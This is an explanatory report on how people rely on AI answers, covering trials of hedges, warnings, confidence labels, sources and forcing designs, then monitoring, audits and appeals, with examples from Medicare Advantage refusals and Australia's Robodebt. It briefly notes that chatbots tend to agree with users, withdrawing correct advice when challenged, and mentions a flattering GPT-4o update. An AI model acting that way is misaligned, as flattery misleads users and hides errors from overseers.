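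The evidence conflicts more sharply on hedges. In the *REL-A.I.* trivia game, people seldom relied on hedged replies, but in the real conversations, hedged answers prompted only slightly more checking than others. Players in the game saw only the opening phrase, so they had little else to judge by. In a real answer, users may not notice one "might" among several paragraphs of plain statements. Some users may also respond to a hedge by searching the web, which the transcripts would not record. Developers probably shouldn't expect hedges to change behaviour as much in ordinary use as they did in the game.

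The programming studies also complicate the finding that people prefer systems that serve them worse. Developers who now refuse to work without AI are probably right that it helps them, but in early 2025 developers were also convinced that it was helping when it was slowing them down.

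## Trials of warnings, stated uncertainty, sources and prompts to check

In real conversations, users question a hedged answer only slightly more often than a plain one. Researchers have therefore tested other ways to make people careful, including general warnings, confidence labels, links to sources, and designs that make users think before they see an answer. Many of these lead people to accept fewer of a system's wrong answers, but may also lead them to accept fewer right ones. Some of the trials can't show whether users' judgement improved or they just became warier, because they didn't measure discrimination, which is how well users tell right answers from wrong ones.

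### General warnings

Some systems, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, show a general warning below the chat that they can be wrong. The warning is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt.

In a German experiment, 508 people read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum size the researchers had set in advance. People's ratings were much more closely linked to their existing attitude to chatbots than to the disclaimer.

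Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about what they had learned about the chatbot's data sources. Excluding those who failed didn't change the result. All the chatbot's information was correct, so a disclaimer that lowered its credibility would have made people's judgements worse. The experiment shows how people react to a disclaimer but can't show whether one helps them spot errors.

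Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested a much more thorough warning on 500 US adults. A baseline group of 116 saw only the usual short disclaimer. The other 384 went through a series of cards that each described one risk, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. For some people the cards covered risks in health care, and for others they covered risks in general. Some also learned how language models produce such errors. Everyone then read the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

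The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, nearly half a standard deviation (d = -0.45). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining how the models work made no clear difference. But people who had seen the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. They averaged 3.85 out of 5, against 3.97 in the baseline group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their comments, many said they would verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

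The cards lowered trust more for some uses than for others. People became less comfortable using chatbots, relative to web search, for medical questions and for advice on living with a health condition, but their preference for chatbots as companions hardly changed.

The cards also lowered trust most among people who knew little about language models. In the baseline group, these people trusted chatbots most and were surest they knew when to use them. Lowering their trust was probably an improvement, although the researchers measured knowledge with only two questions. Their lower confidence may also have been an improvement, since they could have been sure and wrong. Zhou, Tu and colleagues didn't observe whether anyone accepted a right or wrong answer, so we can't tell from their results whether either change helped.

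### When a hedge helps

A system can hedge some answers and not others, so hedges can help users tell which answers are less reliable in a way that a general warning can't. This works only if the hedged answers are wrong more often than the rest.

As an invented example, suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and hedges 20 of its answers. Users accept 90% of the unhedged answers and 50% of the hedged ones, and they have no other way to tell which answers are right.

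| Answers with a hedge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| 16 right, 4 wrong (random) | 82% | 82% | 0 points |
| 10 right, 10 wrong | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| 18 right, 2 wrong | 81% | 86% | -5 points |

When the system hedges at random, it hedges a fifth of its right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones, so users reject more of both and are no better at telling them apart. In the third row, the system hedges half of its wrong answers but an eighth of its right ones, and users get better at telling right from wrong. In the last row, most of the hedges are on right answers, and users would be better off ignoring the hedges.

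More generally, let $w$ be the share of wrong answers that carry a hedge and $r$ the share of right answers that do. If users accept plain answers at rate $a_p$ and hedged ones at rate $a_h$, discrimination is

$$(a_p - a_h)(w - r).$$

The first factor is how strongly users react to a hedge, and the second is how much more often hedges appear on wrong answers than on right ones. If either is zero, the hedges don't help. Making hedges more noticeable increases only the first factor, which makes matters worse if hedges appear less often on wrong answers than on right ones ($w < r$). In a simulation, Steyvers and colleagues increased the second factor by matching a model's wording to its internal confidence.

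The formula assumes that users react to a hedge only by discounting the answer, but they might check it instead. Suppose they check every hedged answer and then accept 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Even random hedges then raise discrimination to 16 points, because users accept 90% of all right answers and 74% of all wrong ones. With 10 hedges on right answers and 10 on wrong ones, discrimination reaches 40 points. A random hedge can therefore be useful as a reminder to check, but so could any other reminder that people act on.

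### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. The fourth group had no AI, and everyone could use any other source they liked. For one group, a random half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, a random half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The third group saw no hedges.

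People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often than those who saw none (75% against 81%) and gave more correct answers (73% against 64%). Both differences were statistically significant. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed 78% of the time and answered correctly 68% of the time, and neither figure differed significantly from that of the group without hedges.

The researchers also analysed right and wrong answers separately. Because each question had only two possible answers, the accuracy figures show how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

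| Answers shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

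Discrimination was better in the first-person group even though the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, probably because the hedges prompted people to check. People in that group said they had searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. They also seem to have taken more care with the plain answers, perhaps because the hedges had shown them that the system could be unsure. This explanation is only plausible, because the groups as a whole did not differ significantly in how much checking they reported. The researchers also had not planned the separate analysis before collecting the data.

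There is only thin evidence that first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") work better than impersonal ones ("It's not clear"). The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. They did differ in willingness to use the system, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. People who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the system's limits, while those who saw impersonal hedges more often thought the question was hard or the evidence conflicting.

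The group without any AI did best, with 74% of its answers correct. This was partly because the system was wrong half the time, far more often than a current chatbot would be on most questions. Hedges therefore reduced the harm from an unreliable system but did not remove it.

### Confidence labels

A confidence label appears beside an answer instead of in its wording. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of label on 5,151 US adults who already used AI. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong answers included watering a snake plant every day and a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

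Some answers had a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence expressing agreement or doubt among sources. Others had only icons showing sources, or no indicator. The researchers attached high- and low-confidence indicators to both right and wrong answers.

People rated answers labelled high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those labelled low-confidence 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label influenced ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The label's effect didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. This fits the table of invented hedges, in which random hedges raise or lower acceptance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

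The researchers then told people whether the answer had been right and asked about trust again. The differences between types of indicator disappeared, and trust depended almost entirely on whether the answer was correct. This is reassuring only when users learn whether an answer is correct before they act on it.

Even a well-calibrated confidence label, meant to show which answers need checking, can mislead people who misunderstand it. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought that 85% of the answer was right, or that the answer was an 85% match to its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that."

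These results are about impressions, since participants saw a single screenshot and had no decision to make. People might pay more attention to a label if they had to act on the answer, or they might learn to ignore it if the label was often wrong.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Links to sources give users something to judge an answer by besides the system's confidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with advice from an AI called Theta, and half of the advice was wrong. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

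| Advice shown with | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | -11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | -4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% |

Some discrimination scores are negative because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, and the wrong answer to such a question often seems more plausible than the right one. The changes between rows are more informative than the scores themselves.

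Adding sources to a bare answer made people accept more right advice and less wrong advice, widening the gap between the two acceptance rates by a statistically significant 16 points. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong advice. Adding an explanation to an answer that already had sources raised acceptance of wrong advice from 68% to 77%, which undid most of the sources' protection against wrong advice. A chatbot that writes a persuasive paragraph above its links may make those links less useful.

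People clicked on a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had sources. In their comments, 45 people said they had rejected Theta's answer when a source contradicted it, which is a good reason. Another 29 said they had rejected answers that came without sources, and others said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. These last two reactions don't depend on whether the links support the answer.

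The links in this trial were real and relevant, and usually led to accurate information. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made unsupported statements. Sources like those could raise users' confidence without giving them a sound way to check the answers.

Developers should also be wary of relying on people's own reports of whether they read sources. In the 2024 medical experiment, participants clicked on links for about a third of questions but said they had used their own reading of the sources for about two thirds. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. One explained that if the title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

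Explanations sometimes help people notice errors, because the explanation for a wrong answer may contradict itself. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but its figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent put the share at about half. People accepted wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it wasn't.

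That is weak evidence that contradictions protect users. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and the three questions may have been easier in other ways. Even if the effect is real, most people still accepted an answer whose explanation contradicted it. A model that contradicts itself less often would also give users fewer such clues, whether or not its answers were better.

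### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt quick judgements and make people think about a problem. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

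In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The researchers analysed results from 199 people. The table combines the three forcing designs because the researchers found no significant differences between them, and it covers only the choice of which ingredient to replace.

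| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion followed | no suggestion | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, but they didn't significantly improve accuracy across all meals, probably because people also rejected more good suggestions. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly in about 72% of meals if its suggestion appeared at once, and about 67% with the forcing designs. Discrimination, the gap between how often people followed right and wrong suggestions, therefore rose from roughly 8 points to 19. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss on right suggestions cancelled most of a much larger gain on wrong ones.

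For the full decision, which included the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better on the first choice by following it every time.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, but their evidence is a correlation. People who gave a system lower ratings for trust and preference tended to do better when its suggestions were wrong, though the design may not have caused the lower ratings. The average preference rating was 3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the ordinary designs, which isn't a significant difference.

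People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking rated the forcing designs significantly lower for both trust and preference, even though these designs helped them most consistently. People who enjoyed such thinking less didn't rate the designs significantly lower, but they benefited less consistently. A company that dropped a forcing design because people who enjoy effortful thinking complained might be removing it from the users it helped most consistently.

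### Trials with language models

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three measures using advice from GPT-4o. They gave 400 people two logic questions from a US law school entrance test and two photographs of jars full of beans, whose number they had to estimate. Everyone answered both before and after seeing the advice, which came in one of four kinds:

- Ordinary advice stated an answer and explained it.
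- Advice with a disclaimer added a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information".
- Highlighted advice marked in red or pink the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- Implicit advice gave the reasoning but left users to work out the answer.

The table gives the results for the logic questions when people's first answer differed from the advice.

| Kind of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
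|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three interventions reduced overreliance on these questions. Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, which the researchers measured as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. This is surprising, since the same disclaimer appeared on right and wrong advice. As with random hedges, it may have prompted people to check the advice, which they could do on a logic question by rereading the argument.

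The disclaimer's success may also be due to chance, because the result was only just significant (p = .04) and the researchers made many comparisons. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve final accuracy on the logic questions or appropriate reliance on the bean estimates. It may have helped less with the bean estimates because people can't easily check advice about how many beans are in a photograph.

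On the bean task, implicit advice mostly made people rely less on both helpful and unhelpful advice. They moved their estimate towards helpful advice 67% of the time instead of 91%, and towards unhelpful advice 57% of the time instead of 85%. They had to do the last step of the calculation to learn what the model recommended, and many may have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

A different problem with highlighting is that a model may give a word in a true claim a low probability because several other words would have fitted equally well. It may also give a high probability to every word of a common falsehood. In the earlier formula, $w$ may therefore be hardly larger than $r$. Users can't be expected to know this, and Bo and colleagues told them only that the highlighted words were uncertain.

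People's confidence in their own answers was also a poor guide to how well they had decided. On the logic questions, it rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. A developer who chose a measure because people said it made them surer of their answers could easily pick one that made their decisions worse.

### What the measures cost

The main drawback is that people reject good answers, which becomes a bigger problem as systems improve. Suppose a prompt makes users reject an extra 20% of all wrong answers and an extra 4% of all right ones. When they reject an answer, they work out their own, which is right half the time.

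| Per 1,000 answers | System right 75% of the time | System right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrong answers rejected | 50 | 10 |
| Correct answers gained | 25 | 5 |
| Extra right answers rejected | 30 | 38 |
| Correct answers lost | 15 | 19 |
| Net change | +10 | -14 |

The same prompt has the same effect on users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in both columns, but it helps users of the weaker system and harms users of the stronger one. Much of the evidence for these measures comes from systems that were wrong a quarter or half of the time. With a more accurate system, a prompt has to be far more selective to be worth using, unless accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. That may be true in medicine, where a patient who rejects good advice might lose an hour asking a pharmacist, while a patient who accepts a dose five times too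 high could be seriously hurt.

Another drawback of warnings is that people stop reading them when they are usually unfounded, which Bo and colleagues call alarm fatigue. Their disclaimer had little chance to cause this, because each participant saw it only four times. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might see it thousands of times. The researchers suggest varying the wording of a disclaimer or showing it only when errors are particularly likely.

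These measures can also make people less careful. In the Theta experiment, people said they would probably ask a follow-up question after 65% of wrong answers that had neither an explanation nor sources, but after only 26% of those that had both. With both, they were also more confident in their final answers, which were wrong about as often. Zhou, Tu and colleagues describe earlier research in which certification labels raised people's trust in a system before they used it and lowered their vigilance. Users who have stopped looking for errors will accept more of them, even if the system deserves its certificate.

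Finally, these measures may lower the ratings users give a system. Participants in Bo and colleagues' trial rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice, and said it gave them less confidence. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, although those people answered more questions correctly with it.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only for the few decisions they are likely to improve. This would reduce most of these drawbacks, since users would face fewer interruptions, reject fewer good answers and have less reason to ignore the remaining prompts. Choosing those decisions is difficult because the system has to identify where it is likely to be wrong and where the user could do better.

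## Monitoring, independent evidence and ways to challenge a system

Reminding people to check an answer does little for those who can't check it. Someone who asks a council's chatbot whether a part-time job will reduce their housing benefit can't easily work out the answer themselves, and may not discover for months that it was wrong. Their trust can still be justified, but only if other people have tested the chatbot, keep testing it and will correct its mistakes.

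### An assurance case for a benefits chatbot

Suppose a city council wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit, and writes an assurance case to show that the chatbot is fit for that use. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the case | What the council decides | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 2% of answers contain an error that could cost someone money or make them miss a deadline | Nobody can test the chatbot, because "helpful and accurate" could mean anything |
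| Evidence | Benefits advisers check 1,500 answers to real questions | The council has only its impression of how good the answers sound |
| Limits of use | The chatbot passes questions about irregular earnings to an adviser | People with irregular earnings get much worse answers than the overall figure suggests |
| Monitoring | Advisers check 1,000 randomly chosen answers a month | The council still quotes last year's test after the benefit rules have changed |
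| Withdrawal threshold | The council switches the chatbot off if a month's sample contains 12 or more serious errors | Managers argue about whether each bad month is bad enough |
| Complaints | A team can correct the advice and accept a late claim | People who lose money through wrong advice never get it back |

The advisers find 15 serious errors in the 1,500 answers, or 1%. The council can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.5%, so the evidence supports the claim. But nine of those errors are in the 150 answers to people whose earnings vary from week to week. That group's error rate is 6%, three times the limit. The other 1,350 answers contain six errors, or 0.4%.

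This is why the council has the chatbot hand over questions about irregular earnings. With a printed warning, users would have to work out whether it applied to them. However, the 0.4% figure makes the chatbot look slightly more reliable than it is, because the council chose what to exclude after seeing where the errors were. The council should test the narrower chatbot on new questions before release. It should also watch some tenants use it, since a tenant who reads "you may qualify" as "you will be paid" might never send in the form.

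If the chatbot normally gets 0.5% of answers seriously wrong, a monthly sample of 1,000 contains five such errors on average. By chance alone, the count would reach the threshold of 12 in about one month in 180. If the error rate rose to 2%, the sample would contain 20 on average, and the chance of reaching the threshold that month would be 98%. If the rate rose to only 1%, the chance would be about 30%, so smaller increases usually take longer to detect.

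The complaints team needs the power to accept late claims, because an apology alone doesn't help a tenant who missed a deadline. It should also pass confirmed errors to the advisers who do the monthly checks, because one complaint may reveal a mistake that the chatbot is repeating to hundreds of people.

Tate adds that each decision about a system needs its own case. Evidence that justifies a trial with 50 volunteers doesn't justify opening the chatbot to the whole city.

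In *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)*, Glomsrud and Bach (2023) rank the people involved with an autonomous ferry for the Norwegian city of Trondheim by how directly an accident would affect them. Passengers and swimmers come first, then developers, then investors, insurers and regulators. For the chatbot, tenants would come first, so the council should ask them whether the 2% limit is acceptable. Glomsrud and Bach argue that involving passengers early would help them trust and use the ferry, but they support this with an imagined scenario, not a measurement.

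### Monitoring after release

Complaints can fall while a system gets worse. If a system gives $N$ answers, of which a share $e$ are wrong, and users notice a share $d$ of the errors and complain about a share $c$ of those they notice, the number of complaints is

$$N \times e \times d \times c.$$

Suppose the council's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month and 500 are seriously wrong. Users notice one error in ten and complain about one in five of those, so the council receives 10 complaints. An update then raises the number of seriously wrong answers to 2,000 but makes them more plausible, so users notice only one in fifty. They notice 40 errors and complain about 8, so complaints fall by a fifth even though errors have quadrupled.

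Ratings are worse still, because a user who likes a wrong answer will rate it well. The random sample doesn't depend on users noticing errors, and the advisers would expect about 20 serious errors in it instead of five.

Random samples usually miss rare errors. If one answer in 10,000 tells someone in danger of eviction to do the wrong thing, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including such an answer. Yet about ten people a month receive this advice. The council therefore also needs to investigate individual incidents, even when average accuracy is high.

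The council also has to watch for drift, a change in accuracy after release. If the government changes the benefit rates, correct answers become wrong even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The supplier may also replace the underlying model. After any such change, the council can rerun a fixed set of questions whose current answers it knows. It can also track what people ask about, because many questions about a new allowance would mean that the original test no longer resembled real use.

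The people checking a system can fail too. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car whose driver must suddenly take over after hours of boredom, and quotes a warning that people are very bad at a task when all they do is monitor it. An adviser reading a thousand mostly correct answers is in a similar position. The council could estimate how many errors advisers miss by planting known errors in the sample. If advisers catch 8 of 10 planted errors and find 12 real ones, there were probably about 15 real errors in total.

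Monitoring real use caught the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but that fault was blatant. Averages can hide a subtler fault even from people looking for it. More than half of the people in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, belong to Medicare Advantage plans run by private insurers. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. Insurers report their overall refusals to the government each year, and the rate is below 8%.

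The inspector general of the US health department collected more detailed data for June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the health research organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals. Insurers may have had good reasons to refuse such expensive care, but nobody could have known to ask about them from the overall figure. The government doesn't yet routinely collect refusals by type of care. It began a pilot in 2026 and expects to require the data from 2027.

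### Outside tests and audits

A council that has paid for a chatbot wants to find that it works, so its own tests are weaker evidence than tests by an outsider with nothing to gain. The outsider also needs access to the right material. For example, Chandna and colleagues needed the code to find the flaw in Wen and colleagues' experiment on misleading answers.

Getting access to evidence about a system can take years. In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over an algorithm called nH Predict. They allege that the company used it to cut off care that patients were entitled to. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes a March 2026 order requiring the insurer to hand over a wide range of documents about its AI-driven claims process. Until then,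 outsiders had to rely mostly on the company's account and the results of appeals.

The inspector general's work shows that an audit can reveal patterns no patient could see from a single refusal, but also that an audit can be limited. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to enter skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. It found that insurers refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else.

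But the report examined one month and appeared two years later, and insurers could have changed their methods by then. The inspector general also had power only to recommend action, and the agency that runs Medicare neither explicitly accepted nor rejected the recommendations.

Independence is often a matter of degree. Glomsrud and Bach work for DNV, a company that provides assurance and helped develop the assurance approach for the ferry they describe. An assessor who joins a project early understands the system better and can get faults fixed before release, but may find it harder to report later that the project has failed.

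The scope of an audit matters as much as who carries it out. An auditor could confirm that the council has a monitoring plan, a threshold and a complaints address without reading any of the chatbot's answers. A tenant who hears that the chatbot "passed an independent audit" needs to know whether the auditor checked the answers and whether the chatbot has changed since.

### Telling a chatbot it is wrong

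Objecting to an answer in the chat is a poor way to correct a mistake, because models tend to agree with users. Suppose the council's chatbot correctly tells a tenant to report a pay rise, and the tenant replies that this can't be right. The chatbot may apologise and withdraw good advice. If the advice was wrong and the chatbot backs down, the tenant is better off, but the next person to ask may get the same wrong answer. In both cases, nobody at the council learns of the problem.

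A real challenge puts the case before someone who can examine the facts and change the result. Australia's merits review is a strong example. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that a tribunal takes the place of the official who made the decision, considers any new evidence and makes a fresh, binding decision. A court usually considers only whether the original decision was lawful and, if it wasn't, sends the case back.

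Even a good mechanism for challenging a decision burdens the person who uses it. Welfare reviews are free, but those involving Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, took a median of 16 weeks in 2023–24. Someone who can't pay this month's rent may give up before then. A human reviewer may also defer to the system.

### Appeals against insurance refusals

People may rarely challenge decisions even when most challenges succeed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed, or about 380,000. About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

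Some insurers use AI to review requests, but these figures don't separate out the refusals that involved an algorithm. They are evidence about how well appeals correct refusals in general, but can't show whether algorithms make more mistakes than people.

The table compares all services in 2024 with three kinds of care in June 2024. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of all refusals | Most errors stand if more than this share of unappealed refusals was wrong |
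|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 10% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 21% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 19% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 20% |

For every 1,000 refusals of a nursing facility, patients appealed 180 and won 171. Nobody reviewed the other 820. To see how many errors that leaves, let $a$ be the share of refusals that people appeal, $s$ the share of appeals that succeed, and $q$ the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. If appeals succeed exactly when the refusal was wrong, the share of all errors that they correct is

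$$\frac{as}{as + (1-a)q}.$$

If unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones, $q$ would be 0.95 and appeals would correct only 18% of the errors. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so $q$ is likely to be lower. If $q$ were 0.5, appeals would correct 29%. They would correct more than half only if $q$ were below about 0.21. That is hard to believe when almost every appeal succeeds, so most wrong refusals of nursing care probably stand.

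That conclusion is less certain if insurers reverse refusals that were reasonable when they made them. The first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. KFF also points out that an insurer may prefer to reverse a refusal, because one it upholds goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. Fewer than one in five patients appeal, so reversing refusals for those who do may cost the insurer little.

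Failed appeals are no better as proof that the insurer was right, since the insurer itself judges the first appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares three markets in 2025. The largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. Only in Medicare Advantage does an upheld refusal go automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers look harder at the first appeal. The comparison fits that explanation, though the markets also differ in their patients and services. (The 67% covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests, so it doesn't show a fall from the 80.7% of 2024.)

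The overturn rate was especially high where the algorithm in the lawsuit may have been involved. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, processed half of all nursing-facility requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves. HHS OIG found that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal, according to AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. The company replies that the tool helps to plan care and doesn't decide coverage, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The inspector general's figures can't settle the dispute because they don't show what part the tool played in any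 refusal.

$q$ can't be estimated from appeals, because it concerns the people who don't appeal. Independent doctors could estimate it directly by reviewing a random sample of unappealed refusals, much as the council's advisers check random answers. Even for patients who won their appeals, the first refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated calculation to reclaim welfare payments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system spread the annual income evenly over every fortnight and compared the result with what people had reported.

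Suppose a woman claimed benefits for 13 fortnights while she had no work, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had A$1,000 of unreported income in each fortnight on benefits, although she had truthfully reported earning nothing. If she couldn't prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier, the department would demand money back. This error could occur without machine learning, and it affected people with irregular earnings, the same group that the council's chatbot served worst.

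*Accountability and justice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

Few people appealed at first. The AI Incident Database records 106 applications to the tribunal in the financial year up to 28 February 2017. YourLifeChoices reports that by the end of March 2018, 450 people had appealed and the tribunal had decided 416 cases. The tribunal left 265 debts unchanged, varied 10 and set aside 141 (34%).

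The department played this down. In SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal*, a spokeswoman says the decisions set aside were less than 0.1% of the reviews that had found a debt. That figure compares 141 successful appeals with more than 141,000 debts, almost none of which the tribunal had examined, so it is reassuring only if every debt that nobody appealed was correct.

It would also have been a mistake to assume that 34% of all the debts were wrong, because the people who appealed weren't a random sample. The tribunal's reasons for setting debts aside were more useful than the percentage. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the averaging method was unlawful, and did so four more times that year. A fault in the method affected every debt that relied on it, whether or not anyone appealed.

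A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found more than 400 cases in which the tribunal wasn't satisfied that averaging had produced an accurate debt. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the law that might have ruled it out, so even the failed appeals were weak evidence that the debts were sound. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains why these rulings changed so little. The department neither followed Carney's reasoning nor appealed against it. An appeal would have moved the case to a higher tier, whose decisions were public. The lower tier's hearings and decisions were private, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn from them.

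The royal commission's report, quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, found that the department also had no system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials. Those decisions provided independent evidence about the scheme's errors, but nobody was responsible for compiling it.

The Ombudsman's outside investigation did no better, concluding in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and the royal commission found that the official hadn't mentioned this advice at a meeting with the Ombudsman's staff. The favourable conclusion then did further harm, because the department's spokeswoman cited it in 2018 to defend the scheme. An audit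 that depends on what the audited organisation chooses to reveal can increase people's confidence without giving them better reason for it.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its chief legal adviser found that parts of the process broke the law. It later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people affected shared about A$112 million in 2022, and a court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, about a decade late for someone wrongly pursued in 2016. The commissioner found it "disheartening" that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other institutional checks were ineffective, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator.

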